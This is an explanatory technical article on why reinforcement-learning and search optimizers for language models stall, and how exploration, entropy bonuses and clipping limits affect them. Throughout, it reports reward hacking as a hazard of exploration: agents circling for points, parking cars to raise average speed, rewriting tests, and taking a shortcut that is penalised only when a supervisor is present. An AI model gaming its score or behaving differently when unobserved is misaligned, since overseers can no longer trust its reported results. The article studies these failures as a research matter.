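# How far a stalled optimizer should be allowed to explore

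## Stalls, exploration and the gap between score and goal

An optimizer is any process that changes behaviour or candidate solutions to raise a score. Optimizers appear here in three settings. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm has a model attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a numerical reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A search program asks a language model for many candidate solutions, such as versions of a piece of code, scores them, and asks for new ones based on the best, without changing the model itself. An agent working on a task, such as a language model that edits a program and runs its tests, changes its approach between attempts until the tests pass or it gives up.

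Any of these can stall, or plateau, which means the measured score stops improving for a period. The operator can then stop, repair something, or push the optimizer to try new behaviour by adding randomness, widening the search or telling the agent to persist. Exploring this way sometimes gets the optimizer unstuck, but it also leads to behaviour that nobody has checked, where a rising score is weaker evidence that anything has improved.

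### Exploration and the local optimum

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action or output. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition, a function that assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state can be a prompt and the action can be a whole reply.

A policy exploits when it repeats what has scored best so far, and explores when it tries something else, which usually lowers its score but may find something better. An optimizer that only exploits can settle in a local optimum, where its behaviour scores better than any small variation of it but much worse than some quite different behaviour.

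*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes a clear case. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid worlds rendered as text. In one of these, Island Navigation, the agent must cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. Each step subtracts one point, and reaching either the goal or the water ends the episode. The smaller models learned to walk into the water. An agent that drowns quickly loses fewer points than one that wanders and never finds the goal, so the training algorithm, which compares a handful of attempts, reinforced drowning. The score rose slightly and then went flat. One run of the largest model found the goal and scored about +45, close to the maximum, so a much better policy was possible. The other runs could not learn it because training can only reinforce behaviour that the model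 samples.

*Reasoning with Exploration*, a 2025 paper, describes the same problem in models that train on mathematics and similar checkable tasks. It reports that too little exploration weakens sustained multi-step reasoning, and performance then levels off or even falls. A plateau is therefore a reason to try more exploration. But scores also go flat when an optimizer is already close to the best attainable result or when the scoring has broken, so a stall is only grounds for suspecting a local optimum.

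### The score and the goal

On the island, the score matched what the designers wanted, but usually the two differ slightly. The proxy reward is the score the optimizer receives, which stands in for the true objective. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it during the run. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true objective.

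The best-known example comes from a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

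Economists knew the general problem long before. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The usual short form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that are often grouped under that name.

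Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form and the only unavoidable one. If the score equals the true value plus random error, a candidate with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a lucky error. When value and error are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, the expected true value is half the score. Measured in standard deviations of the true value, the highest-scoring of 10 candidates will on average score about 2.2 and have a true value of about 1.1, while the highest-scoring of 1,000 will score about 4.6 and have a true value of about 2.3. A wider search still finds better candidates in this model, but the score overstates their value by a growing margin.

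Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument whose readings predict storm damage until the wind exceeds the instrument's design limit, after which it reads too low. Data from calm days cannot show that the relationship changes in stronger wind.

In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything, and a coding agent that rewrites the tests raises its score without improving the code.

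Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. The standard example, which may not be true, is a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality falls off under heavy optimization. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

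How much damage follows depends on the errors in the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, meaning how common very large discrepancies are. This is a problem for anyone planning to explore, because observing familiar behaviour gives the least information about the tail.

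Goodhart's law is also less universal than its reputation suggests. Karwowski and colleagues optimized proxies of varying quality in thousands of small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random ones. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. In the rest, optimizing the proxy all the way gave at least as much true reward as stopping early.

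### Where the two come apart

Designers choose a proxy because it seems to track the goal in the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalizes this by defining a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the situations a base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. The base policy is an example of a reference policy, the trusted or starting behaviour from which departure is measured.

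Laidlaw and colleagues used a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among many human drivers as one of their test cases. The true objective is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. A policy trained on speed alone learned to park cars across the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic then flowed freely and average speed rose, but the drivers behind the parked cars never arrived. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so data from ordinary traffic could not have revealed this flaw in the proxy. In all five of their environments, which included insulin dosing and chatbot training, the optimized policies reached situations that the base policy hardly ever reached, and the correlation broke down in those situations.

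The problem is sharper when the proxy is learned from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies from a starting model, called the policy, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people prefer. Training then changes the policy until its replies no longer resemble those that people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) examines this in a two-dimensional toy problem where the true reward is known. The reward model ranked pairs accurately around the starting policy but became less accurate as the policy moved away, and the true reward improved for a while and then got worse. The paper also shows that collecting more comparisons from the starting policy does not fix this. Unless the reward model can represent human preferences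 perfectly, the version that fits best around the starting policy is generally not the one that fits best elsewhere.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. The theorem concerns this full set, and a designer who cannot perfect the score can still restrict which policies the optimizer may reach.

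A proxy can remain accurate after the policy starts to change. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training a small language model against an automated judge while logging the true correctness of all 25,600 sampled answers in each run. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy for all 100 steps, even though the answers changed and the judge had not been calibrated on them. A hundred steps on questions with an answer key is an easy test, but it shows that the gap depends on the quality of the score as well as on how far the policy has moved.

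### Measuring spread and departure

Two quantities are usually enough to measure how far an optimizer explores. Suppose a coding agent can edit the program, read the documentation or rewrite a test, and its reference policy assigns these actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. For a policy π over actions a,

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a).

For the reference policy, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, when all three actions are equally likely.

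KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a policy departs from the reference policy, averaged over the policy's own choices:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / π_ref(a)].

Suppose training swaps two of the agent's probabilities, so that it edits the program with probability 0.1 and rewrites a test with probability 0.7. The divergence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or 1.17 nats. The divergence is infinite if the new policy sometimes takes an action that the reference policy never takes.

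| Policy | Edit program | Read documentation | Rewrite a test | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| All actions equally likely | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Always edits the program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 1.17 |

Entropy and divergence can disagree completely. The reversed policy is exactly as random as the reference policy but diverges from it the most. The policy that always edits the program has no randomness, yet it diverges about as much as the policy that picks blindly. Entropy helps to diagnose a stall. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30, leaving it little variety to learn from. But entropy can't be used to tell whether the varied behaviour is trusted,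 which requires comparing the policy with a reference.

### What a push gains and what it risks

The argument for letting a stalled optimizer explore is that it may otherwise stay stuck forever, and that trusted behaviour is rarely the best available. In the traffic simulator, a policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the true reward reached −930, compared with −2,280 for the base policy. A rule forbidding any departure from the base policy would have prevented the disaster, but also this improvement.

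But an optimizer that explores for a higher score will find a flaw in the score as readily as a real improvement. Another of the grid worlds that Çağatan and Zhao used has a short path and a long one, and the short path carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to always avoid the short path. When the researchers added a prompt urging the model to consider unexplored regions, it explored more at first, but then found the shortcut and settled on the same unsafe policy as before, only later. They describe this as a failure of exploration, which seems only half right. The shortcut scores higher when the supervisor is away, so an agent that had tried every path would still choose it.

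Their boat-race world, a small environment similar to CoastRunners, is more troubling. Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile, scoring about 22 with almost no progress round the track. A much larger model, with no training on the task, completed laps and scored 24. More exploration might have led the smaller models to discover laps, but completing them would have raised the score by only about two points.

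Evidence from larger systems points the same way but is less clean. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling trained with reinforcement learning, on identical tasks with software tools. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), gives the exploit rates as 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The comparison covers only one model family and does not separate exploration from the rest of training. In the coding experiments of *SimHack* (2026), the same starting model began to hack its reward at very different times under different training recipes, and a model that hacked more often at the outset did not necessarily make that shift sooner. A rising score does not give warning either. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

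The stakes are higher still when an agent is at work, because trying something new means taking real actions, some of which its users may never have allowed. In all three settings, someone has to decide how far the optimizer may go from behaviour that people have checked. This raises the questions of who sets that limit, what unit it is measured in, and whether it may be loosened when the optimizer stalls.

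## Finding out why progress has stopped

It helps to know why an optimizer has stalled before loosening its limits, because trying new behaviour fixes only some of the causes. The policy may have lost its randomness. Every attempt may earn the same reward, so a training algorithm has nothing to compare. A search may have built everything on a poor early candidate. The task may be impossible or beyond the model, or the score may no longer reflect the goal. The optimizer may also still be making progress that the measurement is too noisy to show. Progress curves look similar in all these cases, but a few measurements that take fairly little effort can usually tell them apart.

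### Noise

Noise is the easiest cause to check. If a model answers 60% of test questions correctly, the standard error of that figure is about 8 percentage points on a 40-question test, 2 points on 500 questions and half a point on 10,000. Small tests can therefore make a model appear to have stalled or collapsed when it hasn't. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four correct answers out of 30 to one. On MATH500, a 500-question mathematics test, the same model's score rose from 48.6% to 63.8%.

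A larger test is the obvious fix. Comparing two versions of a model question by question also helps, because differences in difficulty between questions then cancel out.

### When every attempt earns the same reward

A second cause is specific to how many developers now train language models on checkable tasks. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each prompt several times and a checker gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, which sets how strongly training will raise or lower that answer's probability. In its simplest form, the advantage of answer i in a group of G answers is its reward minus the group average:

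A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G.

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 7/8 and each wrong answer gets −1/8. If all eight are wrong, the average reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the prompt contributes no gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model). The prompt also contributes no gradient if all eight are correct. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that in safety training, the model learns nothing from a group in which every response is unsafe, because no response is better than the others.

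If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a group of G independent attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate per attempt | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | nearly 100% |

With groups of eight, most groups fail entirely once the success rate drops below about 8%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a run in which 85% of groups produced no gradient at the worst point, so the policy was effectively frozen. At a success rate of exactly zero, increasing the group size doesn't help. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with a success rate at or near zero the "dead zone". Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems within 16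 attempts.

The signal also fades when a model gets good at its training problems. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how most advantages shrink towards zero as accuracy rises, while the few remaining errors get large negative ones. Many versions of GRPO divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Such a model needs harder problems, and more randomness would mostly add mistakes.

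The share of groups with identical rewards is therefore the quantity to log, with groups in which every attempt fails counted separately from groups in which every attempt succeeds. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the all-fail share over training and found a correlation of −0.86 with relative performance. The correlation is partly arithmetic, since a model that solves fewer problems will have more all-fail groups, but it makes the share a useful warning.

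Every attempt in a group can fail even when the problems are not too hard. In one of the runs by Yu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that put a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because almost every attempt failed, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from. The sensible response is to return to an earlier checkpoint and fix the length problem.

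### More samples from the same policy

Based on the table, one possible remedy is to draw more samples per prompt. At a success rate of 0.001, a group of 8 contains a success 0.8% of the time and a group of 512 about 40% of the time. Drawing 512 samples does not change the policy, so its entropy and its divergence from the reference policy stay the same, and every sample is one it could already produce. The gain comes from the total number of samples per prompt, since 64 separate groups of 8 would have the same 40% chance of containing a success.

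*BroRL* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had levelled off after 3,000 training steps. One run continued training with the original 16 attempts per prompt, and another used 512.

| Training after the plateau | New samples (millions) | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts per prompt | 10.4 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
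| 512 attempts per prompt | 11.2 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 attempts per prompt, continued | 20.0 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With about the same number of samples, the wider version scored 0.6 points higher on mathematics and code and 1.3 points higher on puzzles. It also kept improving, while the narrow version had fallen from an earlier peak on mathematics and puzzles. Training used only the samples in groups with mixed results, which made up 62% of samples with 512 attempts and 41% with 16.

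Liu and colleagues offer another explanation. Each update also shifts probability among tokens (the word fragments a model writes) that the batch did not sample, which can accidentally make correct ones less likely. In their simplified one-step analysis, the term responsible is proportional to p²(1 − p)^N, where p is the token's probability and N is the number of samples, so it shrinks as N grows. For a token with probability 0.01, the factor (1 − p)^N is 0.85 at 16 samples and 0.006 at 512.

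The researchers conclude that such plateaus come from too little sampling and are not a fundamental limit, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. At equal computing time, the wider version's advantage averaged a third of a percentage point across more than 10,000 individual results. This difference was highly significant in a paired test, but the test measures variation between problems, not between repeated training runs. The wider version also used fewer prompts per step and a higher learning rate. The researchers tried only two group sizes, and on some benchmarks neither version made consistent gains. Still, an easy change that leaves the policy's behaviour alone is worth trying before a riskier one.

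It is not entirely safe, though. If the policy produces a response that cheats the checker once in 1,000 attempts, that cheat will also appear in 40% of groups of 512, and the next update will reinforce it as it would a correct solution.

### Collapsed entropy

More samples help less when the policy gives nearly the same answer every time. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without trying to keep entropy up. In every run, entropy fell steeply while the score rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps, and less than 7% of the gain came after step 800.

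They found that one curve fitted all these runs:

R = −a·exp(H) + b.

R is the score on held-out problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the training data. The score rises as entropy falls, but entropy can't fall below zero. At H = 0 the exponential equals 1, so the score's ceiling is b − a.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. The score is then 25% at an entropy of 0.8 nats, 46% at 0.2, 49% at 0.05 and 50% at zero. A run that has reached 0.05 nats can gain only one more percentage point, however long it continues. The operator can learn this early. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted the scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms produced the same curve.

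In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) proves that, for the kind of policy language models use, the size of the gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy summed over a whole response. Learning must therefore stop as entropy approaches zero, but the proof does not guarantee that the final policy is good. How far it may be from the best policy depends on how likely it is to produce an optimal response, so a model that is almost certain of a wrong answer can be as stuck as one that is certain of the right answer.

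However, the law describes training in which nobody intervenes to control entropy, so the ceiling it predicts comes from the training recipe rather than the model. When Cui and colleagues restrained the few tokens that drive entropy down, their 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 45.8% without the change. They also note that other researchers saw different patterns with other models or off-policy data. Even a good fit does not show that lost entropy causes the plateau. Entropy and performance both change quickly at first and then flatten, so a smooth curve could link them even if something else drove both.

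Later work further weakens the case for diagnosing a stall from entropy alone. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on the same data at two model sizes, and the methods that kept more entropy were not consistently more accurate. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet accuracy on MATH500 rose from 48.6% to 61.0% at one model size and from 36.0% to 71.0% at the other. The study used one run per method. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that performance suffers both when entropy collapses and when it explodes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that low entropy can help a strong model on easy data but can leave a weaker model, or one training on harder data, stuck on wrong answers.

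A single entropy figure mixes useful variety with useless variety. In all 12 of the final models that Yu and colleagues examined, failed attempts had higher entropy than successful ones. A fall in the overall figure may therefore mean only that the model makes fewer mistakes. The fall matters only if the model is also finding fewer different ways to reach a correct answer.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, comes closer to measuring this. While the larger GTPO model's single-attempt accuracy nearly doubled, its pass@64 on the same test fell from 94.8% to 89.6%. The smaller model's pass@64 fell from 92.8% to 85.6%. Both also lost more of their distinct solution strategies than the models trained by the other methods. If single-attempt accuracy has stopped improving and pass@k is below that of the starting model, the policy has probably narrowed too far, which is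 a good reason to restore some randomness.

### A search anchored on a poor candidate

A search can get stuck even though the model behind it never changes. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) examined why identical searches end so differently. They ran the same search ten times on each of three geometry problems, with the same 8-billion-parameter model, prompt and scorer. Each run made 512 calls to the model. At each step the model proposed a change to the best program so far, and the search kept the new program only if it scored strictly higher. A score of 1.0 matched the best published result they used as a benchmark.

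The first problem is to pack 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Some of the model's programs placed equal circles in fixed rows, a method that never scored above about 0.89. Others started with rows and then called a standard numerical optimizer to adjust the positions and sizes, which could reach about 1.0. In one run, the model wrote its first optimizer program at step 13, and the score jumped from 0.56 to 0.84 and reached 0.998 by step 24. In another, the model refined rows of circles for 437 steps, including 233 in a row without improvement. It first tried an optimizer at step 438, and the score jumped from 0.82 to 0.98.

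On the second problem, runs that adopted the same tool, a numerical optimizer, got stuck at lower scores. The task is to place 16 points so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible relative to the farthest pair. Three runs found a simple construction, with 5 points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one, which scores 0.96. The six runs that ended on numerical optimizers finished between 0.58 and 0.95. One of them had accepted five such programs by step 8, reached 0.67, and accepted nothing in the remaining 504 steps. No general rule such as "try an optimizer" would have helped on both problems.

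On the third problem, placing 11 points in a triangle, one run got stuck for a different reason. It had settled on a program that added the same penalty for each point outside the triangle, no matter how far outside, so the penalty gave the optimizer no direction for moving the point back. Of the run's next 466 proposals, 465 left at least one point outside and scored zero. A healthy run that made the boundary a strict constraint reached 0.95.

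In each case the early choice of method limited how far the run could get, and later steps could only refine that method. Xing and colleagues inferred this from reading the programs afterwards, on three similar problems with one small model, so it is plausible but largely untested. It still gives an operator reason to check whether recent proposals are all variations on one method, and how many are invalid. The most direct test is to start several fresh runs. If some of them soon do better than the stuck run, the task itself was not what stopped progress.

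Starting fresh runs is also a mild form of exploration, since the model, prompt and scorer stay the same. The researchers divided the 512 calls among ten parallel runs of the triangle problem, favouring the promising ones, and got an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.68 for the single-run method. The difference is only about the size of its standard error, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

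### A real ceiling

Sometimes progress stops because there is little left to find. The hardest part is telling whether a run is near the best possible score or only appears to be. The arrangement of 5 and 11 points is the best of its kind, and a run that reaches 0.96 can look finished, but searches with a 14-billion-parameter model averaged above 0.99 on the same problem.

For language models, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, propose counting the problems a model never solves in k attempts. They observed that further sampling rarely adds new solutions once k is large. They gave three related models 640 attempts at each of 60 competition problems. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from outside the model raised its pass@k, while subsequent reinforcement learning did not, and left more problems unsolved. Each kind of training also made some previously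 solvable problems unsolvable. In a separate comparison, letting a model run code raised pass@k. This limit therefore depends on the policy and its tools, and new information is more likely to raise it than added randomness. *Max Out GRPO Signal* had some success with providing such information by giving the model the opening part of a known solution.

Even 640 failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a problem with a success rate of 0.001 has a 53% chance of producing no success in 640 attempts. A group of 512 attempts at the same problem would still often include a success. Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability, because a checker that tests only the final answer will accept a lucky guess. Deng and colleagues inspected a sample by hand and found that sound reasoning supported most of the correct answers.

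Sampling alone cannot show whether a task is impossible or just too hard for the model. To find out, the operator can submit a known correct solution to the scorer. If the scorer rejects it, the task is broken, and an optimizer can score well only by cheating. If no solution is known, a stronger model or a human expert can attempt the task.

### A score that no longer follows the goal

All the measurements so far assume that the score reflects the policy's quality. But a policy can keep getting worse while its score stays flat, and its accuracy can fall while its score rises, as in the run that Verma described. These problems can't be detected from the reward alone. If every answer in a group gets full marks, for example, the advantages are zero whether the model has mastered the task or found a flaw in the checker.

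The operator needs a second measure that the optimizer does not train on, such as hidden tests, a known answer key or human review of a random sample of recent outputs. Occasional checks are enough to show whether the gap between this measure and the optimizer's own score is growing. If it is, the score needs to be fixed before anyone widens the search.

| Cause | Sign | Is wider exploration the right response? |
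|---|---|---|
| Noise | The change is smaller than the standard error, or repeated runs differ by as much | No. Use a larger test or repeat the run |
| Every attempt fails | Most groups contain no success, but a much larger sample contains a few | Not at first. Take more samples from the same policy, or add easier problems |
| Every attempt succeeds | Most groups are all correct, and an independent check agrees | No. Use harder problems |
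| Collapsed entropy | Entropy is near zero and pass@k is below that of the starting model | Yes, within limits |
| Poor early candidate | New proposals vary one method, and fresh runs overtake the stuck one | Yes, beginning with fresh runs |
| Ceiling for this model | Very large samples contain no success, but the scorer accepts a known solution | Rarely. Add information or tools, or use a stronger model |
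| Impossible or broken task | The scorer rejects a known correct solution, or no solution exists | No. Repair the task or drop it |
| Score no longer follows the goal | An independent measure is flat or falling while the score rises or holds steady | No. Repair the score first |

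## Raising randomness during training

If a training run has stalled because its policy lost variety, the obvious remedy is to restore some randomness. The oldest method is an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for staying random. It is simple to add but hard to control in language models, and researchers have proposed several replacements. They have mostly judged these by accuracy on mathematics problems, which does not show how the extra randomness affects safety.

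### How an entropy bonus works

Ordinary training maximizes the expected reward. With a bonus, it maximizes

J = expected reward + γH,

where H is the policy's entropy, averaged over the tokens of a response. The coefficient γ sets how much reward the training will trade for one more nat of entropy.

At each position, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these logits z into probabilities π. The training algorithm computes how H would change with each logit, multiplies the result by γ and adds it to the gradient from the rewards. For token k,

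∂H/∂z_k = −π_k (ln π_k + H).

This is positive when π_k is below e^(−H) and negative when it is above, so the bonus pushes unlikely tokens up and likely ones down.

The same formula applies to the coding agent described earlier, which edits the program, reads the documentation or rewrites a test with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.80 nats, which puts the dividing line at 0.45. The gradient is −0.31 for editing the program, +0.16 for reading the documentation and +0.15 for rewriting a test. A small step in this direction raises the probability of rewriting a test by almost the same percentage as the probability of reading the documentation.

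The bonus formula does not include the reward. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and only the bonus affects the update for that prompt, unless the algorithm discards such groups or also applies a KL penalty. Stalled runs often have many such groups, so a bonus can push the model a long way towards random output.

The entropy bonus is also slow to restore exploration once a policy has collapsed. When a policy chooses between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the bonus's gradient on the rarer option's logit is 0.20. At 0.999 and 0.001, the gradient is 0.007, nearly 30 times smaller.

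Choosing γ is the hardest part. For a single decision, the policy that maximizes J gives each option a probability proportional to exp(reward/γ). Suppose a model chooses among 150,000 tokens, of which one earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. The best policy picks the right token practically always when γ is 0.01 and 99.97% of the time when γ is 0.05. When γ is 0.1, it picks the right token only 13% of the time, because there are so many wrong tokens that their small probabilities add up to 87%. Real training is more complicated, but experiments show a similarly narrow range between a bonus too small to have an effect and one large enough to ruin the model.

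### Fixed bonuses in practice

*Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the French company Mistral tried a fixed entropy bonus while developing its first reasoning models. When a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics, entropy fell despite the bonus. When Mistral added code problems and kept the same coefficient, entropy exploded. The company dropped the bonus.

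The right entropy bonus also depends on how difficult the problems are. In *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several coefficients for the bonus. A stronger bonus improved accuracy on competition problems but reduced it on grade-school ones. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both, and the answers became much longer.

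The worst result comes from Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with a bonus coefficient of only 0.002 averaged 23.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.6% without the bonus. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% instead of 57.4%. They traced the damage to individual tokens. Ordinary training had gradually eliminated unlikely but useful words such as "wait" and "however", which can open a new line of reasoning. The bonus did not restore them properly, and it made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more common in the middle of mathematical arguments.

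### A higher clipping limit

One alternative changes a limit that most of these algorithms already contain. GRPO and its relatives often reuse a batch of samples for several updates, and they limit how far each update can move a token's probability. They divide the token's new probability by its probability when the model generated the batch. If the token belongs to a successful response, the incentive to raise its probability disappears once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε.

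With the common setting of ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before the incentive to raise it further disappears, while a token at 0.9 can reach 1. The limit therefore mainly restricts rare tokens. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 lets the rare token reach 0.0128. If that token hit the limit in every batch, it would climb from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22.

Unlike a bonus, this change only helps tokens that appeared in successful responses, which probably explains why it is more stable. In the Mistral experiments, it kept entropy steady on mathematics, while entropy fell gradually on mathematics plus code. Rastogi and colleagues still had to adjust the setting by hand, between 0.26 and 0.28, while training their larger model. They used 0.3 for the smaller one, which started with lower entropy because they had first trained it on worked solutions.

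A higher limit is not always enough, and it has no effect if the algorithm collects a fresh batch for every update, because the ratio is then always 1. Huang and colleagues found that their 14-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% with fresh batches and no entropy control, slightly above the 56.2% it reached with reused batches and a higher limit.

Correcting an entropy collapse can take several attempts. The entropy of Verma's search agent collapsed at step 30, then exploded in the second and third versions. In the fourth, a higher clipping limit alone did not solve the problem. The fifth used Clip-Cov, Cui and colleagues' method for restraining the few tokens that drive entropy down, and entropy then rose and fell by shrinking amounts.

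### A coefficient that follows a target

Zhang and colleagues kept the bonus but made its coefficient adjust itself. Their method, Adaptive Entropy Regularization, measures the policy's entropy at the first training step and sets a target H* at a fixed fraction of it. After each step, it updates a global coefficient α:

α ← max(0, α + η · sign(H* − H)).

α rises by a small amount η when entropy is below the target and falls by η when entropy is above it. Because α cannot go below zero, the method can stop adding randomness but cannot remove it.

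The method then gives the bonus more weight on harder problems. If a share g of the model's attempts at a problem succeed, the coefficient for that problem is α(ρ − g)/ρ when g is below a chosen threshold ρ, and zero otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a problem the model solves once in eight attempts gets 75% of the full coefficient α, and one it never solves gets all of it.

On four mathematics benchmarks, the adaptive bonus raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 43.9% to 51.1%, and its pass@32 from 64.0% to 72.5%. The gains were similar at 8 billion parameters. These results support the claim that entropy bonuses failed mainly because their coefficients were fixed. However, Clip-Cov reached average accuracies of 50.1% and 55.0% on the two models, within about a point of the adaptive bonus, so the bonus may not be essential.

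### Protecting unlikely tokens

After their bonus failed, Huang and colleagues proposed Lp-Reg, a method that tries to preserve unlikely tokens that make sense and ignore the rest. It first removes every token whose probability is less than 2% of the most likely token's. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, the cutoff is 0.012, so "wait" at 0.03 stays and "cost" at 0.002 is removed. Lp-Reg then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which gives a proxy distribution.

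The method then penalizes the policy for moving away from this proxy, but only at tokens that are among the least likely 0.5% or 1% in the batch, survived the filter, and belong to a response with a negative advantage. This is meant to stop training from eliminating a useful word merely because it appeared in some failed attempts. When the researchers removed the filter, entropy exploded and performance collapsed.

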